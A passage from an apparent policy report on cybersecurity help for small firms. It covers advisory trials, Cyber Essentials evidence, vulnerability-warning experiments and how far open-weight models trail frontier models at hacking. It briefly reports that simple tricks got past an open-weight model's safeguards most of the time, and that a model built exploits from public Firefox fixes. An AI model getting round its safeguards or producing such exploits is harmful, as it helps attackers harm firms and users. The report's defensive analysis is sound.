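| Colombia, individual | 53 firms, and 53 for comparison | 500 hours | $28,950 | Better practices, unclear effect on sales |
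| Colombia, group | 53 firms, and the same 53 for comparison | 408 hours, shared by three to eight firms | $10,500 | Better practices, sales up 28% to 33% |

The Mexican cost is an estimate based on 200 hours of advice at Colombia's hourly rate. The Mexican firms are the closest in size to the joinery business, with 14 workers on average. Each met consultants from one of nine local companies, according to the trial's working paper. The practices that improved varied widely between firms, as expected when consultants work on whatever each firm does badly.

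The Indian trial tested whether advice could work at all, under close supervision by researchers and at a price no small firm would pay. Colombia's government then wanted to know whether a cheaper version would work on a larger scale. It recruited 159 car-parts makers with an average of 59 staff. The researchers sorted them into sets of three similar firms and, within each set, randomly assigned one to individual advice, one to group advice and one to neither.

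All 159 firms, including the comparison group, first received a diagnosis of their weaknesses and a plan for improvement, so the trial measured the added value of helping a firm carry out its plan. That is close to the question for a security adviser, because what the MEP's security service provides is roughly a written plan. The help led firms in both advised groups to adopt 8 to 10 percentage points more of 141 good management practices than the comparison firms, which had adopted 56%.

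In a Colombian trial, group advice cost about a third as much as individual advice and worked at least as well. *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia*, published in June 2026 by Innovations for Poverty Action, which helped run the trial, reports that over ten years firms in the groups were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to survive than the comparison firms. The survivors had 55% higher sales and 48% higher profits. The estimated effects of individual advice were about half as large and too imprecise to trust.

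The figures for sales and profits compare only surviving firms, which reintroduces some selection bias. This probably understates the gain. Group advice improved survival most among firms that started with the weakest management, and their survival should lower the average for firms that received it.

The reason a group should do better than a personal consultant is less certain. Iacovone and colleagues found that a firm's improvement followed the learning of its whole group rather than the quality of its best member, so the weaker firms weren't just copying the strongest. Firms told interviewers that they had compared operations with their peers and discussed common problems. Managers may need that comparison because they can overrate their own firms. Trained interviewers using a standard survey gave Colombian firms an average score of 2.50, while the firms' managers gave them 3.76. American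 managers also overrated their firms, but by much less (3.57 against 3.32).

With only 53 firms in each group, the draw left the comparison group with more metalworking firms and lower starting productivity. The researchers adjusted for each firm's starting point, but effects this large from so few firms deserve some caution. It is reassuring that the Mexican trial, with smaller firms, also found large and lasting growth.

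### How much of this carries over to security?

The advice that clearly worked took many hours. A Colombian firm with its own consultant got 500 hours, and each firm in a group of five used about 80. The AI-assisted security visit described earlier takes only 20 hours, so the energy audit is a better guide to its likely effect. The audit led willing plants to carry out about half of what the auditors recommended.

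Much security work is easier than reforming a company's management, though. A second login step, like a new motor, keeps working after the adviser leaves, so short visits could be enough for changes to settings. They are less likely to create lasting habits, such as closing an employee's accounts on the day the person leaves. Owners' responses to operational advice in the energy audits suggest that they will also refuse more of these changes than changes to settings.

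The harder difference is that owners can rarely see whether security advice has worked. A plant with a new motor gets a smaller electricity bill, and firms in the Colombian groups could watch their sales grow. But suppose an adviser's fixes cut a firm's yearly chance of a serious break-in from 2% to 1%. About 99 of every 100 owners who follow the advice will avoid a serious break-in that year, as will about 98 of every 100 who ignore it, so neither group learns much from experience.

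The payback can also be too slow for a sensible manager to accept. If a new router costs 1,000 pounds and halves a 2% annual chance of losing 5,000 pounds, it saves an average of 50 pounds a year and takes 20 years to pay for itself. A manager who wants the money back in 1.2 years will say no, and is right to from the firm's point of view. Advice alone won't change that decision, but a subsidy or a customer who insists on the router might. Cheap fixes can pay back much faster. In the joinery example, adding a second login step took two hours and saved 400 pounds a year, so the adviser mostly has to get it done before leaving.

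Owners also tend to think their security is better than it is. SSE, a consultancy that prepares defence suppliers for the military's security rules, has checked more than 60 of them and says that on average they were much further from compliance than they believed. In ManufacturingTomorrow's *The CMMC Readiness Gap* (2026), SSE recalls one owner who left all the IT to a nephew who "dabbles in computers". SSE sells compliance help, so it has a reason to report a gap, but its account is consistent with the Colombian managers who overrated themselves. Advisers therefore have a reason to begin with a scan instead of the self-assessment that the MEP centres use.

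Group advice may transfer better than expected. Six joinery businesses probably use similar machines and the same few office packages, so an adviser could show all six owners how to turn on the second login step in one morning, and each could do it on the spot. If half of the 20 hours were shared among five firms, each firm would need 12 hours of the adviser's time, and 500 advisers could reach about 67,000 firms a year instead of 40,000. Some owners will not want to discuss their weaknesses in front of competitors, so an adviser could discuss scan results privately and use the group for the changes everybody needs.

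A government could test all this with a randomised trial, provided it measured changes in behaviour rather than break-ins. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in serious break-ins from 2% to 1% a year would take about 2,300 firms in each group. If 47% of firms use two-factor authentication without a visit, and visits raise that to 62%, about 170 firms in each group would be enough. At 1,000 pounds each, the visits would cost 170,000 pounds, and a scan a year later would show how many firms still had two-factor authentication switched on.

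## Does outside security help reduce harm?

A programme's success can mean that firms take the help, that they fix weaknesses because of it, or that they avoid break-ins as a result. Most programmes report how many firms take the help because that is easy to count. A scan a year after an adviser's visit can show whether a firm still has two-factor authentication switched on, but not whether this prevented a break-in. The best-known figure on break-ins comes from Cyber Essentials, Britain's certificate for basic security.

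### The 92% figure

Cyber Essentials grew out of investigations into attacks on several large organisations. According to Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a forerunner of the NCSC concluded that the attackers were capable but had used fairly ordinary techniques, and that one or more of five controls would have stopped them. The five are firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which account, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the standard certificate, a firm completes an online self-assessment, which an outside assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Firms must renew every year.

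Clark, then cyber security minister, said in the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government could now prove the scheme worked, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeated the figure.

The 92% figure comes from the company that provides the free cyber insurance bundled with the certificate, as Anne W explains. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) describes an older figure, based on 2022 data, in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The 92% figure presumably uses the same comparison. Clark, Anne W and DSIT did not give the number of claims or policies, or say whether the insurer had adjusted for firms' size or industry.

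Certified firms may differ from the others in two ways unrelated to the five controls. The first is selection bias, since an owner who gets a certificate was probably more careful already. Certified firms may also be less likely to claim after a break-in, because their insurance came free with the certificate and some will have forgotten about it. The comparison firms presumably chose to buy their policies, and may have done so because they expected trouble.

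Those possibilities fit into a short formula:

ratio of claims = *e* × *s* × *r*

Here *e* is a certified firm's chance of a break-in divided by what that chance would have been without the certificate, so 1 means the certificate has no effect. *s* is certified firms' risk of a break-in before certification divided by that of the insurer's comparison group, and *r* is the same ratio for the likelihood of claiming after a break-in. The ratio of claims is 0.08. If certified firms were half as likely to be victims before certification and half as likely to claim, *e* would be 0.32, and the certificate would still prevent 68% of break-ins. For it to prevent none, *s* and *r* would have to multiply to 0.08, which would happen if both were about 0.28. That is possible, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap in claims.

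Technical studies also support the controls. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study which found that they dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses an attacker could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt fully with 69% of the 137 weaknesses that applied to at least one firm, and partly with another 29%. Both studies tested the controls when properly in place, and both predate AI that can turn a patch into an attack within hours, which matters most for the control on security updates.

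The insurer may already have the data for a better comparison, because applicants must say why they want the certificate. About 29% certify because a customer, regulator, insurer or funder requires it, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which reworks government data. Those firms did not choose to certify out of caution, so selection bias should be smaller among them. If they also claimed far less often than the comparison group, the official figure would be much more convincing. If they claimed much more often than firms that certified by choice, either caution could explain most of the gap in claims or reluctant firms could be doing the minimum.

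Even if the 92% cut is real, it may be worth little to the firm itself. If the firm has a 2% yearly chance of losing 5,000 pounds, as in the earlier illustration, the cut saves it 92 pounds a year. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* (2023) estimates that organisations spent 4,941 pounds on average to get certified, including consultants and new equipment. That average covers organisations of every size, so a small office would usually spend less. But DSIT's 2025 summary cites an estimate by the accountancy firm KPMG that a significant attack costs a British business almost 195,000 pounds. With a loss that large and the same 2% chance, the certificate would save about 3,600 pounds a year and pay for itself in 17 months.

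The KPMG figure is an average over firms of all sizes, leaves out attacks costing under 500 pounds, and is based mostly on American data. The far smaller losses in the official British survey could also be roughly right, if a few firms suffer enormous losses. Whether certification is worth the cost to a joinery business therefore depends mostly on the chance of a rare but very expensive attack.

### What certified firms said had changed

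DSIT commissioned Pye Tait Consulting to carry out two evaluations. The first, published in 2023, looked at how the scheme runs, and the second at its effects. Neither counted successful attacks, because the evaluators thought attacks were too infrequent, and firms too reluctant to disclose them, for a survey to measure the difference. They asked about confidence and behaviour instead.

The impact evaluation used a survey of 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Most of the certified group were small, with 32% having fewer than 10 staff and 31% having 10 to 49. Scheme officials and assessors passed the survey on to this group, so nobody knows how many organisations received it or how those that answered differ from the rest. For the never-certified group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations and 6% took part.

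Among certified organisations, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 76% had taken steps beyond the five controls. They rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among uncertified organisations. This could be because certification teaches owners about the risks, or because worried owners get certified.

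But uncertified organisations had similarly high confidence in their own security. Pye Tait Consulting reasonably attributes this to probable overconfidence. If uncertified owners can feel protected when they aren't, though, certified owners can too, so the 82% is weak evidence of protection.

The evaluators also asked certified organisations how fully they would have put each control in place if they had never joined the scheme. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If these answers are accurate, the certificate changed very little. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that some organisations overestimated what they would have done without it, and some evidence supports this. Of 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, a more elaborate international security standard, but not Cyber Essentials, 42% met only some of the five controls. The scheme also led one large company to discover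 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and the company doubted that anyone would otherwise have monitored them.

The evidence on suppliers is thinner than the minister suggested. Clark told the anniversary audience that organisations requiring the certificate from third parties have fewer incidents through them. In the evaluation published the same day, 8% of certified organisations had noticed such a reduction and 57% said it was too difficult to judge. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) gives a stronger example. The wealth manager St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its partner network and reports around 80% fewer incidents, though this is the company's own account and has no comparison group.

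The 2023 evaluation raises a question about how much the certificate guarantees. Of the 95 certification companies that answered a survey, 36% were not confident that they and their competitors applied the scheme consistently. Among 47 organisations that had let their certificate lapse, the most common reason was difficulty keeping up with changes to the controls.

### How few firms hold the certificate

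The earlier total of 61,430 certificates counts every Plus holder twice, because a firm needs the standard certificate first. CyberSmart removes the double counting and gets 46,245 for the year to June 2026.

| Staff | Standard certificates | Share of businesses of that size | Share with Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 9.6% |
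| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 25.8% |

These shares are slightly too high because one organisation can hold several certificates. Even so, the share for firms with 10 to 49 staff is well below the 12% that reported having one in the official survey. Some owners probably confuse the certificate with something else, which is a reason to prefer records to surveys when judging these programmes.

About 3.3% of businesses with staff hold the certificate. If it prevented 92% of break-ins at those firms and they were otherwise typical, the national total would fall by 3%. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasts the government's praise for the scheme with record levels of attacks, but so few firms take part that the national trend is poor evidence of whether the scheme works.

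### Telling owners about their own weaknesses

Better evidence on whether firms fix security flaws comes from experiments in which researchers told owners about specific ones. *Hey, You Have a Problem*, a 2016 paper by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, covers 44,790 vulnerable websites. Of these, 43,865 ran old versions of WordPress, a program for building websites, with flaws that an update would fix. The other 925 were among the world's 10,000 most visited sites. They had flaws that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser and that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. Each of these sites had to work out its own repair.

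The researchers divided the sites at random into five equal groups. For each of four groups, they emailed a warning and two reminders to a different type of recipient. They sent no emails about the fifth group. About a month after the first email, they checked which sites were still vulnerable.

| Who received the warning | Known WordPress flaws fixed | Previously unknown flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
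| Standard addresses, such as info@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The person who registered the site's name | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The company hosting the site | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| National response teams and similar bodies | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Every kind of warning led to more repairs than no warning, by more than chance would explain. But for WordPress the gain averaged only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra repair for every 40 sites warned. For the unknown flaws, about ten warnings produced one extra repair. The WordPress result is more relevant to small firms, because Stock and colleagues think small companies or individuals run most such sites.

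Most warnings failed before anyone could decide whether to act. Recipients opened the reports on 2,064 of the 35,832 sites, or 5.8%. Half the messages to standard addresses at WordPress sites bounced, and spam filters caught others. The five largest hosting companies in the experiment were responsible for 2,082 sites and opened none of the reports.

When somebody did open a report, the site fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. Roughly,

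extra share fixed = *v* × *f*

where *v* is the share of owners who see the warning and *f* is the share of those who then act because of it. With 5.8% and 40%, this gives 2.3 points, close to what happened with WordPress. AI could raise *f* a great deal by writing instructions for the exact system a firm has, or by making the repair itself. But if *f* rose to 100% and *v* stayed where it was, only 5.8% of firms would benefit. If half the owners saw the warning and *f* stayed at 40%, the share would be 20%. That is optimistic, because owners who read such emails are probably more willing to act than those who don't, but it suggests that delivery deserves more attention than the quality of the advice.

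Even the poor result could be good value, because emails cost so little. If a national scan found 140,000 British firms with a known flaw, and warning them cost £100,000, a gain of 2.5 percentage points would mean 3,500 extra repairs at about £29 each. An adviser's visit at £1,000 would have to fix about 35 such flaws to match that cost per repair, though it can also fix problems that no outside scan would find.

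Warnings can also do harm. One hosting company threatened to sue the researchers' university, and some hosts told site owners that their sites would go offline unless they fixed the flaw quickly. A small shop taken offline could lose several days' sales over a fairly minor flaw.

### The wording and the sender

In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues ran a similar experiment on network equipment, including industrial control systems that anyone could reach from the internet. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail, the language, and whether the message linked to a website with more information. Sending full details directly to the network's registered contact worked best, and led about 11% more contacts to act than in a group that received nothing. Most contacts still did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and repeat messages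 made no difference.

Stock and colleagues found the opposite about including detail in the emails. Their first emails linked to the technical report instead of including it, so that they could track who opened it. They later sent full details to the sites that were still vulnerable in the group they had not yet contacted, and those with WordPress flaws did worse than the sites that had received a link. But the sites sent full details had already gone a month without a repair, so they were probably harder cases. Longer emails with several links may also have set off more spam filters. Li and colleagues' finding is therefore the safer guide, though it comes from network operators, who probably know more about security than a shop owner does.

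The sender seems to matter more than the wording. Much of the success among the response teams and similar bodies came from Ops-T, a closed group of security professionals who know and vet one another. It accounted for about half of the opened reports on previously unknown flaws in that part of the experiment. The German national team also seemed more willing than others to pass warnings on, and it had dealt with the researchers' university before.

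Stock and colleagues cite a separate study in which Google warned website owners that someone had broken into their sites, using the service where they already managed how those sites appeared in its search results. Direct contact made a clean-up 50% more likely and shortened infections by 62%. These owners had a stronger reason to act because the break-in had already happened, but the warning also came from a company they knew, in a place they expected it. For a small firm, the nearest equivalent senders are its IT provider, its bank and the tax authority.

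Some repairs needed no message to the firm. Nine of the popular websites shared one faulty component from an outside supplier, and all nine were repaired on the same day when the supplier fixed it. They accounted for almost a tenth of repairs among warned sites with unknown flaws. This small example supports working through suppliers.

### Repairs that would have happened anyway

Of the WordPress sites that received no warning, 23.3% became safe within about a month. Many had updated to a newer version, and some had gone offline or stopped using WordPress. If Stock and colleagues had warned every site, they could have counted more than 11,000 repairs and credited them all to their emails. The emails accounted for about a tenth of that number.

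The same problem affects the results from automated and AI tools. Suppliers in the NSA's free testing programme dealt with 70% of the weaknesses it found, but there was no untested group to show how many they would have dealt with anyway. Routine updates would have removed some of them. But penetration tests also find weak passwords and bad settings, which updates don't fix, so the programme was probably responsible for a much larger share of the fixes than the emails were.

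The figure of more than 1,000 weaknesses from Britain's government AI pilots has the same gap, and Project Glasswing's figure of 10,000 is the number of serious flaws found, not the number fixed. Neither number is a good guide to what an AI tool would achieve at a firm of 12 people.

A small-firm programme could avoid this problem cheaply. Because it cannot help everyone at once, it could draw lots to decide which firms go first and scan those still waiting. The waiting firms would be no worse off than in an ordinary queue, although the programme should contact them at once if a scan finds something dangerous. Stock and colleagues similarly warned their control group at the end of their study.

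### From help taken to break-ins avoided

The table shows how far the evidence for each programme goes.

| Programme | Help taken | Weaknesses fixed | Break-ins avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | 46,245 certificates in a year | Firms' own answers, with outside tests for the 15,185 that also got Plus | 92% fewer insurance claims, with no published adjustment for differences between firms |
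| Free Cyber Essentials Plus for small organisations | 311 organisations | All passed an outside test, but some may have met the standard already | Not reported |
| Emailed warnings | 5.8% of reports opened | 2.5 points more than with no warning for known flaws, 10 points for unknown ones | Not measured |
| NSA testing of defence suppliers | 1,000 suppliers | 70% of weaknesses found, with no comparison group | Not reported |
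| British AI pilots | Public bodies only | More than 1,000, with no comparison group | Not reported |

The emailed warnings have the only randomised evidence here, and it stops at the second measure. Cyber Essentials is the only one with figures on the third. Combining the three measures gives a rough idea of what a programme achieves:

break-ins avoided per year = *N* × *a* × *d*

where *N* is the number of firms helped, *a* is the share that fix their weaknesses and would not have done so otherwise, and *d* is the fall in the yearly chance of a break-in at those firms. Suppose the 500 advisers described earlier visit 40,000 firms a year at a cost of 40 million pounds. If half the firms make changes because of the visit, and these cut their yearly chance of a serious break-in from 2% to 1%, the programme avoids 200 break-ins a year. Each costs 200,000 pounds to prevent, or about 67,000 if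 the changes last three years.

That is good value if a break-in costs a firm 195,000 pounds and very poor value if it costs 5,000, although harm to customers and suppliers would add to either figure. The value also depends on how common attacks become. If cheaper AI attacks raised a firm's yearly chance of a break-in from 2% to 10%, and the same changes still halved it, the programme would avoid 1,000 break-ins a year. If the changes lasted three years, preventing each break-in would cost about 13,000 pounds.

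## Can a programme reach enough firms in time, and last?

The value of a programme also depends on when it arrives. With the 500 advisers in the last example, each month of delay allows about 17 more serious break-ins if a firm's yearly risk is 2%, and about 83 more if cheap AI attacks raise that risk to 10%. A late programme is still worth having, but delay does more harm as attackers adopt AI.

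### How long the head start is

Ee and Kraprayoon put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at about eight months, which now looks slightly long. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap directly and reports results from the summer of 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On the long attacks it matched a model from November 2025. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

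Later estimates are similar. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) scored GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on an index of hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new simulated networks, a Chinese model whose files came out in November matched an Anthropic model from June. The gap in general ability is shorter, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days on 3 December.

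| Estimate | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

AISI trusts the short tasks more than the long attacks because it has many more of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. However, an average can be a poor guide to how far an open-weight model gets in a complete attack. NIST reports that on AISI's 32-step company network, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5.

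In the summer, AISI had warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the big jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. At least one, GLM-5.3, soon came close. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it can also build complete attacks without help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, but Lee and Barry also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model.

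The head start is shorter still for a firm outside the first group of users. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview in April, everyone else could use a model of the same class from June, and GLM-5.3 came out in August. The partners had about four months, and other defenders had two, part of which they lost to the American government order that withdrew the model. In general,

time left = *G* − *R* − *T*

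where *G* is the gap before attackers get a comparable model, *R* is how long the developer restricts its own, and *T* is how long a programme takes to reach the firm. With *G* at four months and *R* at two, a programme has to reach the firm within two months. One that takes ten months arrives eight months late.

But the race starts again with each big jump in AI ability. A programme that already has firms' phone numbers and permission to change their settings has a small *T* every time, which is a good reason to build a permanent channel instead of an emergency one.

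### How fast attackers use a known weakness

The average time from the release of a software patch to the first known attack using the flaw has also shrunk. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measured it at 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus 7 for 2025, which means that on average attackers struck a week before a patch existed.

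Patching can still protect firms when the average is negative. Suppose attackers use four flaws ten days after the patch and a fifth 75 days before it. The average time from patch to attack is minus 7 days, yet a firm that updates within a week is safe from four of the five. The average also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws never are.

Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. According to CPO Magazine's summary of Verizon's annual report on breaches, the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 over roughly the same period, and organisations had patched only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of those under attack. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so they don't reflect any effect of this year's stronger AI models.

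Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what those models add. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its fixes before the update reaches users. For each of six Firefox versions, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. Each time, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer if the visitor simply opened the page. Each attack cost about 1,000 dollars in computing and the fastest took 12 hours, although the researchers had spent more than 100,000 dollars on the whole project. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack.

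No adviser could have protected a joinery business from the Firefox attacks, because the update did not yet exist. Only the browser's maker can close the gap between a fix becoming public and the update shipping, either by keeping the fix private until then or by shipping more often. Both Firefox and Chrome now update every week.

Evidence of what criminals do with AI is thinner than evidence of what models can do in tests. Besides the rise the NCSC has seen since September, executives at Palo Alto Networks reported malicious use of commercial AI tools (Otto (2026), *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). In Australia, Queensland's business chamber told a parliamentary inquiry that AI scams were its members' fastest-growing threat (The Queenslander's *Businesses cry out for help to fight off AI cyber risk* (2026)). Most attacks on small firms still seem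 to be opportunistic. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's finding that many victims had their passwords stolen or had unpatched equipment facing the internet. A second login step will still stop many of those attacks after the head start has gone.

### Why some regions got hybrid corn a decade late

Help to Grow: Digital took about ten months from its announcement in March 2021 to its opening in January 2022, longer than any of the estimates of the head start. Reaching enough firms would take longer still, because new practices usually spread slowly at first.

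The classic study of this is *Hybrid Corn*, a 1957 paper by the economist Zvi Griliches. Hybrid corn gave American farmers clearly bigger harvests, yet Alabama took it up about a decade after Iowa. Griliches described each state's adoption with an S-shaped curve,

*P* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *b* × *t*)))

where *P* is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *b* is the speed of the spread and *a* sets the starting date. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/*b* years. That was about four years in Iowa and roughly twice as long in Alabama.

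Griliches attributed the date adoption began mostly to seed suppliers. A corn hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, so each area needed its own, and companies went first where they could sell the most seed for the least effort. The speed and ceiling of adoption depended more on how much each farmer stood to gain. Alabama's farmers adopted late largely because nobody had offered them suitable seed.

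A tool built for offices that use cloud software does not suit a workshop with an old cutting machine. A government can get adoption started sooner by paying for the tool, but it must also make the tool worth using, or adoption will not grow.

The curve also gives a rough estimate of how long basic protections will take to spread unaided. Among British firms with 1 to 9 staff, the share requiring two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in a year. If the ceiling is 100%, *b* is about 0.34 and the share would take another seven years to reach 90%. A programme that doubled the speed would still need nearly four years. Two surveys are a weak basis for a curve, but the estimate would have to be ten times too long for the share to reach 90% within the head start.

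AI itself is further from wide use. In the official survey, 21% of British businesses have AI tools of any kind, and most of those tools are probably not for security. Even if AI spread as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, the share of businesses with any AI tools would take more than three years to reach 90%.

### Cyber Wardens

Australia's Cyber Wardens programme gave small firms free online security training. The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia (COSBOA), which already had ties with the firms it wanted to reach, ran the programme. *Australian Government Concludes Funding for Cyber Wardens Program*, an article on the procurement-news site SamSearch, reports that it started in November 2023 with 23.4 million Australian dollars of federal money and sponsors that included Commonwealth Bank and the phone company Telstra. According to the article, the programme aimed to train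 50,000 to 60,000 people, but just over 20,000 had graduated by January 2026.

If the whole budget went on those graduates, each cost about 1,170 Australian dollars, compared with 390 to 470 at the target number of graduates. The cost would be lower if many more people finished before the programme ended. Australia has roughly a million businesses with staff, so the programme reached about 2% of them in its first 26 months if every graduate came from a different firm, and fewer otherwise.

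The programme could still have been good value. The Queenslander reports an official estimate that the average incident cost 56,600 dollars in 2024/25, so the programme would have paid for itself if one graduate in 48 had prevented one average incident. The number of graduates doesn't show whether that happened.

COSBOA's chair, Matthew Addison, said that new partners in industry, government and the community had "significantly accelerated participation and completions" over the previous 12 months. This acceleration resembles the early part of an S-shaped curve. But the government did not extend the grant in the 2026 federal budget, and the programme stopped when the money ended on 31 July. It had spent most of its time learning how to find firms, and was getting better at it when it closed.

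### What Australia's small firms asked for

In July 2026, the month the money ran out, an Australian House of Representatives committee began an inquiry into the security of small and medium-sized businesses. Its chair, Sally Sitou, particularly wanted to hear from firms with fewer than 200 staff (Pollock, 2026, *Govt opens inquiry into cyber security preparedness of SMBs*). Most owners are unlikely to write to a parliamentary committee, so much of the evidence about them comes from associations and surveys.

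COSBOA asked for a replacement for Cyber Wardens with continuing funding, and for plain guidance on using AI safely. It said 32% of small businesses admitted putting sensitive business or customer information into AI tools. A programme that gave those firms a new model without instruction could make this worse.

The company directors' institute, AICD (2026), wanted a single source of government guidance and an affordable security certificate designed for smaller organisations. It also suggested standards for managed providers and software companies, and opposed broad new regulation of small firms, including an end to their exemption from Australia's Privacy Act. Standards for providers would put the duty on firms that can meet it. Keeping the exemption would spare owners paperwork, but it would also leave customers' data with firms that have fewer legal reasons to protect it.

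The most useful evidence is a survey of 408 small-business owners and managers by auDA, which runs the .au web addresses. Of the respondents, 38% thought their business was too small to be a target. Within that group, 38% used two-factor authentication where it was available, compared with 57% of the others. Nearly half of all respondents thought they couldn't protect themselves if large companies couldn't. Only 36% would look for advice on a government website.

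Among firms that wanted staff training but didn't provide it, 51% cited the cost and 39% the time needed to organise it. Because free training had existed since 2023, many of these firms had probably not heard of it, or were counting their staff's time away from work as part of the cost.

The committee has until 31 March 2027 to report. If the government accepted its advice that day and then took ten months to open a programme, as Britain did with Help to Grow: Digital, help would resume in January 2028, a year and a half after Cyber Wardens closed. On current estimates, open-weight models will match today's strongest closed models at hacking by about the middle of 2027.

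### A timeline for the four approaches

The table shows what each approach could deliver, counting from the day a government decides to act. It uses the record of past programmes where there is one.

| | Within 3 months | 3 to 12 months | After the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access | Credits for firms that already have somebody to use them | A new voucher scheme opens | Take-up grows, if the scheme survives |
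| Advisers | Borrowed IT technicians begin visits | About 75 new accredited advisers, at the pace of Britain's Cyber Advisor scheme | 500 advisers after nearly seven years at that pace |
| Shared centres | Web-address filtering and outside scanning by existing operators | A new centre hires staff and connects its first firms | A national system such as Cyber Shield, which could take five years |
| Suppliers | AI features in products that firms already use | Large customers demand basic protections | New legal duties, from December 2027 in the EU and about 2028 in Britain |

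Every approach can do something within three months, but mostly by adding to an existing organisation. OpenAI's partner programme spread within about three months because the partners already had customers, whereas the NSA took a year to add 800 suppliers to a testing service it already ran. Adviser numbers grow most slowly, unless a government borrows technicians on short contracts, as Knapp did with farmers.

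A government that needs to act quickly would therefore begin with suppliers and simple outside services, and use the months gained to recruit advisers for workshops and other firms that no supplier looks after. If it waited for the advisers, it would protect almost no firms during the head start.

### What is left when the money stops

Some forms of help last much longer than others after funding is cut. A second login step that an adviser switched on will probably still be in place three years later, whereas monitoring stops the day the subscription ends. Suppose a government spends 1,000 pounds on an adviser's visit to one firm and 440 pounds a year on monitoring for another, then cancels both programmes after 12 months. The first firm keeps most of its protection, while the second loses all of it and may need to find another provider quickly. A government that expects its budget to shrink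 should pay for lasting changes first. Even these wear off as staff leave and equipment ages, so they are no substitute for monitoring where funding is secure.

Credits carry the same risk as subscriptions. Daybreak's credits come with a target of about six months, which is long enough to find faults but too short to build a routine that depends on the model. A firm can manage this risk by using credits for one-off jobs, such as an inventory, and paying for continuous work from its normal budget.

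A programme that relies on one developer could also lose access to its model, as the weeks without Fable 5 showed. Open-weight models partly solve this because nobody can withdraw them. AISI lists other advantages, such as being able to run a model privately without sending data back to the developer. They are also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost 12.50 dollars.

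Using a model a few months behind the best matters little for listing laptops or checking login settings. A shared centre or managed provider could use the best commercial model day to day and keep an open-weight one as a backup. Somebody would have to run the backup and test it regularly, so this doesn't suit a dental practice on its own.

Having several funders can help a programme last. Agricultural extension draws on federal, state and county money and has lasted for more than a century. The MS-ISAC, whose federal funding ended in 2025, had to ask thousands of members for fees at short notice. Cyber Wardens had corporate sponsors as well as its grant, but they were not enough to keep it open. If three funders each pay a third, losing one should shrink a programme rather than end it, unless the other two pay only on condition that they are matching the lost funder's money.

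### Whom to serve first

No programme can reach everyone during the head start, so each must choose whom to help first. It can start where the same effort protects the most organisations, or where a break-in would do the most damage.

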